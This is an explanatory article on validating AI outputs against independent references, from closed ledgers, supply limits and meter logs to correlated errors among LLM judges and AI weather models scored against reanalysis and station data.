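# Ground-truth anchors for validating AI outputs: closed ledgers, physical limits and independently recorded data

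## What it means to check an AI output against an anchor

An anchor is a reference that an AI model did not produce and cannot change, and that people can use to check the model's output. For example, a bank statement is an anchor for a generated summary of a company's cash flow, and an airport's landing log is an anchor for a generated answer about late flights. Anchors matter most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models write wrong figures in the same confident prose as correct ones.

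Suppose a model writes a monthly report on a factory, and one sentence says the plant used 1,150 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in June, at a cost of $138,000. A reviewer can check a different part of that sentence against each of three things outside the model: the paid invoice in the company's June accounts, the 2-megawatt (MW) limit of the plant's supply connection, and the utility's meter log.

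### Output, reference, anchor and ground truth

An output is whatever an AI system generates. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, gives content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions as examples. A reference is anything one compares an output with, whether or not it is correct and wherever it came from. A model's report for May could be a reference for its June report, but a poor one, because a model that read the wrong meter in May may well do so again. A reference is an anchor only if it comes from a source other than the model and the model cannot change it. One can check both conditions by tracing how the reference was produced, before knowing whether it is correct.

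"Ground truth" is an older and looser term. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace it to remote sensing in the 1960s, where one meaning was measurement on the ground rather than interpretation of data collected from a distance. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, it generally means information known to be true from empirical evidence, while AI developers use it for the "correct" answers in their training data. Microsoft's *Ground Truth Curation Process for AI Systems* (2025) applies it to verified answers that engineers pull from the system of record, the database an organisation treats as authoritative. The ISO/IEC definition covers only the value attached to a labelled data item, and according to a note, this value need not match the real world. A label generated by the model could therefore be ground truth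 under the standard without being an anchor.

Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth, even direct measurements, because someone decides where to put the sensors and what to count. In one example, researchers cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had images from before and after it appeared, so some recent craters were probably mislabeled. Similarly, the position of an electricity meter determines what counts as "used". The meter log can still serve as an anchor because people made those choices without the model, and a checker can find out what they were.

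### Fluency, confidence and a second model

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers recognised fewer errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. Models that act as judges have a similar weakness. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), nearly all the judge models accepted fewer answers after researchers inserted factual statements that broke up the flow of the reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored 11,055 free-text answers from 15 models, once for how directly each addressed the question and once for agreement with an expert's answer. The correlation between the scores was 0.08. Relevance is not quite the same as fluency, but it too was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

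A model's stated confidence carries more information. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them attach a probability to each answer. It graded the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time can expect to score 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, and five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had an OpenAI model pick open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only 9 of 87, or 10.3%. Forecasting work still to be done is a different task from rating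 an answer already given. The estimates were better at ranking the conjectures. About 71% of the time, a conjecture the model settled had a higher estimate than one it didn't.

A model's confidence can help a checker decide which claims to look at first, but it can't settle whether any of them is correct, because it comes from the same model as the claims. If the model took the June figure from the wrong column, its 95% confidence is based on that column too.

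Approval from a second model is less of an anchor than it seems. Although the second model did not write the output, it can make the same mistake as the first, and a judge model passes the errors it shares. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third by chance. On the Colombian law questions the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Even a different design of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, at grading essays and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language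 models' verdicts repeated the mistake, where independent errors would have given about 50%.

A second model can still be used in the check. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of how language models decide whether software behaves correctly, Mughal and Bilal (2026) distinguish how a verdict is produced from what gives it authority. "LLM as a judge" describes only how the verdict is produced. To find the source of its authority, they ask what one would cite to defend it. If a second model approves 1,150 MWh because the number seems normal for such a plant, one can cite only the model, but if it adds up the readings in the meter log, one can cite the log. *MM-ReportBench* (2026) also uses models to check against source data. Three models each write a database query against the source tables, and a number in a generated report passes if at least two of them agree on it within 1%.

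### The five steps of a check

Here is the whole procedure, applied to the energy figure.

1. Isolate a checkable claim: the plant used 1,150 MWh of electricity in June.
2. Find the matching reference entry: the utility's log for this plant's meter, 1 to 30 June.
3. Align units, dates and definitions: the log holds a reading in kilowatt-hours for every quarter of an hour, so add up June's 2,880 readings and divide by 1,000.
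4. Compare within a tolerance: suppose the total is 1,148.6 MWh. The report rounds to the nearest 10 MWh, so a difference of up to 5 counts as agreement, and the actual difference is 1.4.
5. Give a verdict of supported, contradicted or not covered: supported.

The first step is needed because a sentence often contains several claims. The June sentence makes one about energy and one about money, and they need different anchors. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the company's official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17–1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, yet 37–41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The error rate for claims isn't enough to work out the share of memos with errors.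 If a memo has $n$ claims and each is wrong independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one error is $1-(1-p)^n$. For the agent Codex, with about 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77%, this gives 68%. The observed share was 37% because Codex's errors were concentrated in fewer memos, with about three in each affected memo.

Checking a number against an anchor requires finding the right entry as well as matching the digits. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank protocol for checking figures in generated text, requires each number to point to a record with an indicator, entity, time, value and unit. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) uses a looser test for values that a model extracts from papers on solar cells. Its software searches the paper for the number in any of several forms, so that "548" in millivolts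 matches an extracted 0.548 volts. This test catches an invented number but would accept a real number attached to the wrong quantity.

A check most easily goes wrong in alignment. Luo and colleagues print a sample memo on the retailer Home Depot that lists the company's quarterly sales as $39.7 billion and, under the same heading, its sales of building materials as $52.8 billion. Sales of building materials cannot exceed total sales, so the second figure evidently covers the full year. A checker who searched the filings for 52.8 would find it and miss the error. The automated verifier made similar mistakes, in one case comparing a quarterly figure with full-year evidence. When people reviewed 200 of its "refuted" labels, they confirmed 188, and most of the disputed ones involved the reporting period, the definition of the metric, or evidence too thin to contradict the claim. In the June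 example, the invoice might run from 28 May to 27 June, or include a tax that the report leaves out. If the plant has solar panels on its roof, it uses more electricity than the utility's meter measures.

The tolerance is a choice, and it can decide the verdict. A common form accepts an output $x$ against a reference value $r$ when

$$|x - r| \le \max(\delta, \rho|r|),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed allowance and $\rho$ a proportional one. With $\delta = 0$ and $\rho = 1\%$, the margin in *MM-ReportBench*, a meter total of 1,148.6 MWh would support any claim from about 1,137 to 1,160. That might do for a management summary and be far too loose for a billing dispute. Solatorio gives the case of economic growth in the Philippines, officially 5.7% in 2024: an output of 6% fails under rounding to one decimal and passes under rounding to the nearest whole number. He suggests that whoever publishes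 the data should also publish the matching rule, with exact equality for something like a drug dose.

The third verdict separates missing evidence from contrary evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same three-way split, with "not enough information" as the third label. In Solatorio's protocol, a number that matches no record stays unverified by default, so a failed lookup is never counted as a successful check. Models also confuse missing evidence with contrary evidence. Of the 402 Codex claims that the filings contradicted, 132 were statements that the company had not disclosed a figure that was in the filings.

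### Two senses of a closed ledger

The meter log contains no prices, so checking the cost claim requires the company's accounts. A ledger is closed in time when accountants finish a period and lock it. Any later correction goes into a later month, so June's electricity expense doesn't change. A ledger is closed arithmetically when every debit has an equal credit. The company records the utility's $138,000 invoice as a debit to electricity expense and an equal credit to the amount it owes the utility. When it pays, it debits the amount owed and credits cash.

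Once the June accounts are locked, the model can't change the figure, and it will stay the same between the writing of the report and the check. The arithmetic allows a balance check, in which total debits minus total credits should equal zero. A ledger can have one of these properties without the other. On 2 July the June accounts may balance but still be open because the utility's invoice hasn't arrived, so anyone who checked the report that day would compare it with an incomplete expense. A locked, single-column list of payments can't be checked for balance because it doesn't have separate debits and credits. A zero residual also doesn't show that the amount is correct, since it would still be zero if a clerk mistakenly entered $183,000 on both sides.

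### One-sided checks

June has 30 × 24 = 720 hours, so a 2 MW connection can deliver at most 2 × 720 = 1,440 MWh in the month. If the report had claimed 1,510 MWh, the plant would have needed an average of about 2.1 MW. Unless the plant also generates power on site, a reader could reject that claim without checking any invoices or logs. The actual claim of 1,150 MWh works out at an average of 1.6 MW, which is within the connection's limit, but so are totals of 900 or 1,400 MWh.

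This is a one-sided check, which can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. Mughal and Bilal mention a software test of this kind, which requires any year that a program reports as a leap year to be divisible by 4. A program that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year passes, because 1900 is divisible by 4. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2026) treats its own test as one-sided. The tested models must explain an automated agent's decisions, and the researchers first quiz them on facts about the agent's environment that a separate program has computed exactly. Passing the quiz is necessary for giving faithful explanations, but not sufficient. The five-step procedure therefore gives a claim that passes a one-sided check the verdict "not covered".

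The usefulness of such a check depends on which mistakes are likely. Swapping two neighbouring digits in 1,150 gives either 1,510, which the connection rules out, or 1,105, which it doesn't. Moving the decimal point one place to the right gives 11,500, which fails the check, but moving it one place to the left gives 115, which passes.

### What each anchor leaves unchecked

| Anchor | Result for the June sentence | Left unchecked |
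|---|---|---|
| Paid invoice in the closed June accounts | Supports the cost of $138,000 | The energy used; whether the utility billed correctly |
| 2 MW supply connection | Supports neither figure; would contradict any energy claim above 1,440 MWh | Every energy figure up to 1,440 MWh; the cost |
| Utility's meter log | Supports 1,150 MWh, to the nearest 10 | The cost; any electricity the plant generates itself |

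The checker can also divide the $138,000 on the invoice by the 1,150 MWh in the log and compare the result, $120 per MWh, with the price in the supply contract. A mismatch might mean that the invoice belongs to another site. This check could still miss a faulty meter, because the utility bills from the same readings that fill the log.

If the report also attributes the June figure to a new furnace, none of the three anchors can be used to check that claim. Coverage, the share of claims that can be checked against an anchor, is rarely complete even in favourable conditions. Luo and colleagues tested agents that wrote from the same filings the verifier used. Even so, depending on the agent, 17–24% of the claims either fell outside factual checking or were factual claims that could not be settled from the filings.

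## What makes a reference independent of the model

In the factory example, the utility's meter log is an anchor, but checking the report against it may still miss a mistake. Suppose the model took its 1,150 MWh from a plant dashboard that gets its data from the utility's meter. If the meter reads 8% low, the plant really used 1,250 MWh, and the report and the log contain the same wrong figure. This is a shared error, a mistake present in both the model's output and the reference, so comparing them does not reveal it.

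A reference is independent of a model if its errors do not tend to coincide with the model's errors. Their answers may coincide often, since two good sources are both usually right. Statisticians therefore define independence for a given true answer. If $T$ is the truth, $M$ the model's answer and $R$ the reference's, the condition is

$$P(M, R \mid T) = P(M \mid T)\,P(R \mid T).$$

A reference is independent of the model if, for someone who already knows the truth, seeing the model's answer doesn't help predict the reference's answer. This condition often fails because some cases are hard for everyone. A smudged invoice, for example, can mislead both a clerk and a model. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which combines several imperfect labels to correct the statistics built on them, needs only a weaker version of this condition. The labels may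 share a source of error if the researcher has recorded it, such as the wording of the prompt or the order in which annotators saw the items. The method still fails if the labels share a source of error that nobody recorded.

### The cost of shared errors

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a reference is wrong 5% of the time, and each question has one right answer and 20 wrong ones. In the first column below, their errors are independent and spread evenly over the 20 wrong answers. In the second, every error in the reference repeats one of the model's.

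| | Independent errors | Reference repeats the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% | 90% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.10 × 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.025% | 5% |
| Total agreement | 85.525% | 95% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.03% | 5.3% |
| Share of the model's errors that the comparison exposes | 99.75% | 50% |

The reference is right 95% of the time in both columns, but an agreed answer is about 180 times as likely to be wrong in the second. The rate of agreement would not reveal this problem. The dependent reference agrees with the model more often, so a team that chose the reference that best matched the model would pick the worse one. Measured against the dependent reference, the model would appear to be 95% accurate, when its true accuracy is 90%. Measured against the independent reference, it would appear to be about 85.5% accurate, because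 the reference's own mistakes would count against the model.

Even a little dependence between the reference and the model makes their agreement much less reliable. If one in ten of the reference's errors repeats the model's and the rest are independent, about 0.6% of agreed answers are wrong, roughly 20 times the rate under full independence. This rate also depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so 0.6% of agreed answers are wrong even when the errors are independent.

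For true-or-false claims there is an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two checkers that wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the value measured between the answers of different language models, this rises to 2.1%. It can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better checker.

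### Five questions to ask of a reference

Measuring shared errors in full requires knowing the truth, which the checker usually doesn't. A reference's history is easier to find out, and it shows where shared errors are likely. The five questions here cover the main ways these errors arise, with answers for the meter log.

1. Who or what recorded it? The utility's meter did, and the model took no part.
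2. Did the model train on it? No, if the model's training ended before June.
3. Do the model and the reference rest on the same instrument or method? Yes, if the plant's dashboard gets its data from the utility's meter.
4. Can the model write to it? No, only the utility can.
5. Did the model help to select the cases? No, if the reviewer picked June. Yes, if the model proposed which months to check.

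When people and models work together, it can be hard to say who recorded a reference. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators sorted quotations under 20 labels, some of them after seeing suggestions from a language model. The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds false ones. GPT-4 averaged about 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed its suggestions. The task was subjective, so the suggestions may have led some people to labels they would defend. But a score that rises this much when annotators see the model's answers partly measures how persuasive those answers are.

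Training on the reference is called contamination. A model that has seen the reference answers can repeat them, including their mistakes, as has happened with SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. Contamination is hard to detect from outside. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to three models from 2025, although some of the questions had been settled as early as 2019. It flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right outcome with more than 95% confidence, which was the case for 27.1% of the questions. This rule is rough because it also flags questions that were simply easy and misses leaked answers that any of the models recalled with less confidence.

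A model with write access to a record can make the record match its output. Selection can also make a reference depend on the model, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose a clerk and a model both read 1,000 invoices and disagree on 80. If the team discards those 80 as unclear and uses the other 920 as a test set, the model will score 100% on it, whatever its real error rate. The clerk worked alone and the model can't edit the clerk's entries, but the model's answers determined which entries stayed in the test set.

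The selection of cases can change a result even if no model takes part in the selection. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified 50 medical images with and without AI help. By the dataset's original labels, help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. The researchers then obtained an independent standard from radiologists. By that standard, accuracy on the 27 unambiguous images rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. Both the labels and the set of images changed, so these figures can't show how much each contributed to the smaller gain.

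### Data recorded after training ended

A common defence against contamination is to test a model on data that did not exist when its training ended. If the model has no other access to those data, such as a web search, it cannot have memorised them. But new data can still have other problems. A meter that read 8% low in June will still read low in July, and the error will appear in both the dashboard and the log. A clerk who labels July's invoices after seeing the model's suggestions is still partly recording those suggestions. The date of a record also doesn't determine who can edit it or how someone chose the sample.

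Records that a model has never seen may still not be independent of it, because the model can learn a source's consistent errors along with its contents. Suppose an old accounting system always misfiles the cost of repairs under equipment. A model trained on its records will probably do the same with new repairs, and new records from the same system will match its wrong answers.

### How auditors rank evidence by source

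Auditors have long had to decide how far to trust records that come from the company under audit. Two standards set out general rankings. One is International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which auditors in many countries follow. The other is AS 1105, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator for auditors of listed companies. They largely agree:

| More reliable | Less reliable |
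|---|---|
| Evidence from an independent source outside the company | Evidence only from inside the company |
| Internal records produced under effective controls | Internal records produced under weak controls |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly or by inference |
| Original documents | Photocopies and other reproductions |

ISA 500 also ranks documents above spoken statements, so minutes written during a meeting are better evidence than someone's later spoken account of it. Under these rankings, a balance that the bank confirms directly to the auditor is better evidence than a bank statement supplied by the company, and both are better than the company's own cash account. In the factory, a log that the reviewer downloads from the utility is better evidence than a copy from the plant's shared drive, which the model may have been able to edit.

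Both standards allow exceptions to these general rules. AS 1105 requires an outside source to be knowledgeable as well as independent, and ISA 500 warns that an outside source that lacks knowledge may be unreliable.

Auditors' rankings of evidence deal mainly with who recorded it and who could have altered it before it reached the auditor. That fits a concern that management may have reasons to misstate the accounts. A model can make errors without any motive, and the same errors can appear in an outside source unconnected with the company. If a market-data firm reads company filings with the same language model that is being checked, its database is external evidence in the auditor's sense but may contain the same misreadings. The rankings are therefore a good guide to the risk of tampering but a weaker guide to whether the evidence was produced by the same method as the model's output.

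### How often language models make the same mistake

Two language models may fail on the same questions, and when they do, they may also give the same wrong answer. Studies often measure only one of these. Kim and colleagues got the 60% figure for matching wrong answers from a leaderboard of 71 models. They also examined 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models matched more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and other common features. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

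Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models fail on the same questions. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

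$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18,$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Had they voted independently, Kohli calculates, the figure would have been 99.99%.

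People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The models are also older than today's best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the pattern Kim and colleagues found gives no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be less alike.

Repeated answers from one model are not an independent reference either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. More consistent answers were still somewhat more likely to be right in every condition Ding tested. In a smaller comparison across developers, GPT models and two of three Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

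Choosing a checker from a different developer did little to reduce the false claims that both checkers accepted when Gorbett and colleagues tested it on 15 open models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it represents a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models across families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This happens because the first term in the formula for $FA$, $p_1p_2$, depends only on how often each checker errs, so a more diverse pair gains little if one member is less accurate.

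They also devised a test that can prove some shared errors exist without any reference. It presents each model with two statements of which exactly one is true, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both statements, they share an error. Suppose two models see 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10, and in 6 of those they both accept the true statement as well. The test proves six shared errors. It can't distinguish the other four from agreement on the truth, so its count is only a lower bound. A model that has learned to answer such pairs consistently can bring the bound close to zero without becoming any more accurate.

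A second model can still help find errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that for 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so when the models disagreed, the correct answer was often among their responses. Without an anchor, though, the vote could not show which answer was correct.

### Weather models and the archive they learn from

Researchers can compare the same weather forecasts with several references, only some of which share a method with the models. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, an archive of past weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a reanalysis, which means that for each past hour, ECMWF starts with a short forecast from a physics-based weather model and corrects it towards measurements from stations, satellites and other instruments. The result is a complete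 map of the atmosphere, but its values depend heavily on the physics model in places where nobody measured anything.

Researchers then often score the AI models against ERA5 too. In *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026), a test of lower-precision arithmetic, every forecast starts from ERA5 and is scored against it. ERA5 is an anchor for these models, but it isn't independent of a model that learned from it. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of rainfall, which ERA5 underestimates over the United States. A model that learns from ERA5 may underestimate rainfall as well, and a comparison with ERA5 would not show the error.

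How much this matters depends on the comparison. The half-precision study compares each model with itself at two levels of numerical precision, so an advantage from ERA5 would affect both versions alike. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compare climate models in *AIMIP Phase 1*. They require the AI components of every entry to train only on ERA5 for 1979–2014, then score all entries against ERA5. They acknowledge that observations poorly constrain some ERA5 variables, including surface rainfall, and some of its climate trends. The design is fair among the AI models, which all learned from the same source, but less fair to the conventional physics-based model in the comparison, which did not learn from ERA5.

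A model does not necessarily inherit every fault in its training data. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes how GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on ERA5, helped expose an error in ERA5's near-surface temperatures. ECMWF's method corrects each point using the nearest 50 observations, so where stations are sparse, a single reading can distort the map over a very large region. The error probably showed up because it was irregular. A model can learn a bias that recurs every day but is less likely to reproduce an occasional fault, so its output differs from ERA5 when one occurs.

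### Seven models and 458 Indian stations

Forecasts can instead be compared directly with instrument readings. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, did this for seven AI forecasting systems over India, using 458 ground stations. For temperature and wind in 2022, the average error was 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. For forecasts 15 days ahead, it was about twice as large.

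The models also tended to score best against data like those they had learned from. Six of the seven had their smallest errors against ERA5. The exception was Aurora, a Microsoft model trained on ERA5, ECMWF's operational forecasts and several other datasets, which had its smallest errors against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. GraphCast came closest to ERA5 for forecasts up to a day ahead and to HRES for longer ones, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to a final stage of training on HRES data.

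They conclude that benchmarks based on reanalysis can overstate how good forecasts are. That is right if "good" means close to what a thermometer at a given place will show. But shared errors may not have caused the gap. A station measures the weather at one point, while a value in ERA5 or in these forecasts is an average over a grid cell roughly 25 km across. If a hill inside the cell is 3°C cooler than the valley, a perfect forecast of the average will be wrong on the hill and in the valley.

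Wind forecasts for northern Norway can illustrate how large this effect could be. Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026), in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, compared forecasts with 12 stations among fjords and mountains. They used the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, and by this measure the forecasts missed the stations by 2.89 to 2.96 metres per second. Suppose that ERA5 gave the exact average for every grid cell, and that the wind at the stations differed from that average by 2.7 on the same measure. A forecast that missed ERA5 by only 1.2 would then miss the stations by about

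$$\sqrt{1.2^2 + 2.7^2} \approx 2.95,$$

because the squares of unrelated errors add. Its error would more than double without any shared error. But the same numbers would result if the 2.7 consisted entirely of ERA5's own mistakes and the AI model had learned every one of them. The size of the gap cannot tell these two explanations apart.

Some evidence suggests that ERA5 also has real biases. *WeatherReal* (2024) compared it with a dense network of stations in the United States and found it too warm at most stations in the centre and east, and too cool in spring along the northeastern shores of the Great Lakes. Differences between a point measurement and an area average should vary from station to station, so a difference in the same direction across a region suggests that ERA5 itself is biased, although it could also reflect where people tend to put stations.

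Gupta and colleagues obtained the Indian station data through Meteostat, a service that collects weather records. According to Meteostat's *FAQ*, it replaces missing observations with model data unless users turn this off, and Gupta and colleagues do not mention doing so. If some of the "observations" came from a weather model, they probably resembled the forecasts more than real readings would have, and the true gap could be larger than 15–45%.

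Gupta and colleagues note that ERA5 takes in no rainfall measurements from India, which makes the country's rain gauges more independent of ERA5 than most of the study's references. An independent reference can still be wrong, though. In a separate comparison with the gauges, the AI models predicted slightly too much rain over the season, and the researchers suspect that the gauges read low. Wind and splashing can keep rain out of a gauge, and a sparse network misses local downpours. Comparing the forecasts with ERA5 instead wouldn't show whether the gauges read low, because ERA5's rainfall comes largely from the physics model. This doubt does not affect the 15–45% figure, which covers only temperature and wind.

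### Changing the reference and keeping the forecasts

A better test for shared error adds a competitor that did not learn from the reference. The difference between a point and an average should affect all forecasts on the same grid in much the same way, so it alone is unlikely to explain a ranking that changes with the reference. Chen and colleagues compared HRES with two AI models trained on ERA5, GraphCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3. Both AI models beat HRES when measured against ERA5. HRES had the smallest error when measured against the 12 stations, though only its lead over FourCastNet 3 was statistically significant, and that lead was just 0.07 metres per second.

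These results also show why new data alone do not make a reference independent. The main evaluation covered 2016–2022, while FourCastNet 3 had trained on data up to 2016 and GraphCast up to 2017. Neither model did significantly worse against the stations after its training period, so there was no sign that either had relied on memorised weather. Their advantage over HRES when scored against ERA5 is easier to explain by what they had learned about ERA5 in general. It may also have contributed that the AI forecasts started from ERA5 while HRES did not, and that HRES runs on a finer grid before researchers average it to 25 km, which may help it with winds in fjords.

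*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, carried out in October 2026. It compared forecasts of extreme heat over land in 2022 from two Google DeepMind systems, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's ensemble. The ensemble is a set of 50 physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. The main reference was HRES-fc0, the map of current weather from which each HRES forecast begins. Like ERA5, it combines observations with a physics model, but it uses a newer version of the model and a grid of about 9 km instead of 31 km.

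The two references often differed on when and where heat records occurred. Wessel and colleagues counted a record whenever the temperature in a grid cell exceeded its 1979–2017 maximum for that month and hour. ERA5 contained 622,799 records and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Many of the others fell on similar days or in neighbouring cells, so the references often differed on the details of a heatwave rather than on whether it happened.

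When scored against HRES-fc0, the AI systems were clearly better than the physics-based ensemble. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Most of this lead disappeared when the forecasts were scored against ERA5. The AI systems were still ahead on some measures, but the ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, beat the ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against HRES-fc0.

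Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the change to mountains. HRES-fc0 has a finer grid than ERA5, so it captures temperature differences between peaks and valleys that ERA5 smooths out. The operational AI systems had learned to reproduce this detail. When they gave a high probability to a record that appeared only in HRES-fc0, the forecast counted as a hit against HRES-fc0 and a false alarm against ERA5.

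To decide between the two, the forecasts were scored against data from 5,778 weather stations, with records defined from each station's own history. The AI systems again beat the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. The AI systems also missed fewer records entirely, with 50–52% of station records above every forecast in their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. The station data therefore support the main result, though WeatherNext 2's lead at three days was less than half of what HRES-fc0 had indicated.

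None of these forecasting systems can write to any of the three references, and none helped to select the cases. The references differ on the other questions:

| | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | Weather stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recorded it | Observations combined with a physics model | Observations combined with a newer physics model | Instruments at single points |
| Did the AI models train on it? | Most did, on earlier years | Some did, on earlier years | Not directly |
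| Shared method | The archive's physics model shaped the training data | Also supplies the starting point for operational forecasts | Readings also feed ERA5 and HRES-fc0 |

The station data are thus more independent than the two maps, but not completely. A faulty thermometer could distort ERA5, and a model trained on ERA5 could learn the error. The same thermometer's readings would then appear to confirm the model's forecast. Stations that ECMWF leaves out of both products would provide a stricter test.

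Changing the reference does not always change the result. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of its comparison using ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5 and gets broadly consistent results. Its 1.5° grid is six times as coarse in each direction as the one Wessel and colleagues used, and averaging over such large cells removes much of the mountain detail on which the references differ. *Beyond the record* (2026) also tests forecasts of extremes against both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, but takes its record thresholds from ERA5 each time. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) chooses its reference event by event, using direct observations, such as tornado and hail reports, where they are publicly available and ERA5 where they are not.

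## Closed ledgers: what balancing and reconciliation catch

Bookkeepers record every transaction in at least two places, so some mistakes show up as contradictions within the accounts themselves. A temperature forecast, by contrast, can only be checked against a second source. Testing accounts for contradictions takes almost no effort, even for thousands of entries drafted by a language model. Many mistakes pass the test, though, and finding those requires outside documents, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices.

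### Double entry and the trial balance

An account is a running total for one kind of item, such as cash, rent or money owed by customers. Double-entry bookkeeping keeps a company's accounts consistent with one equation: what the company owns equals what it owes plus the owners' share. *On Double-Entry Bookkeeping* (Ellerman, 2014) gives the example of a firm with assets of $15,000, debts of $10,000 and an owners' share of $5,000. No transaction can change just one of these numbers. If the firm repays $800 of a loan, its assets fall to $14,200 and its debts to $9,200.

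Bookkeepers write such changes as debits and credits. A debit increases an asset or an expense, and a credit reduces it. For debts, sales and the owners' share, it is the other way round. Under this convention, every transaction has equal debits and credits. The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli published the system in 1494, and one of its attractions was that merchants didn't have to use negative numbers. Software can store debits as positive numbers and credits as negative ones, which Ellerman shows is equivalent. In this signed form, the loan repayment is a debit of +800 to debts and a credit of −800 to cash, which add up to zero.

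At the end of the month, the bookkeeper lists the balance of every account in a trial balance and compares total debits with total credits. This balance check has a tolerance of zero, because bookkeepers copy amounts rather than measure them. If the totals differ, there is at least one mistake.

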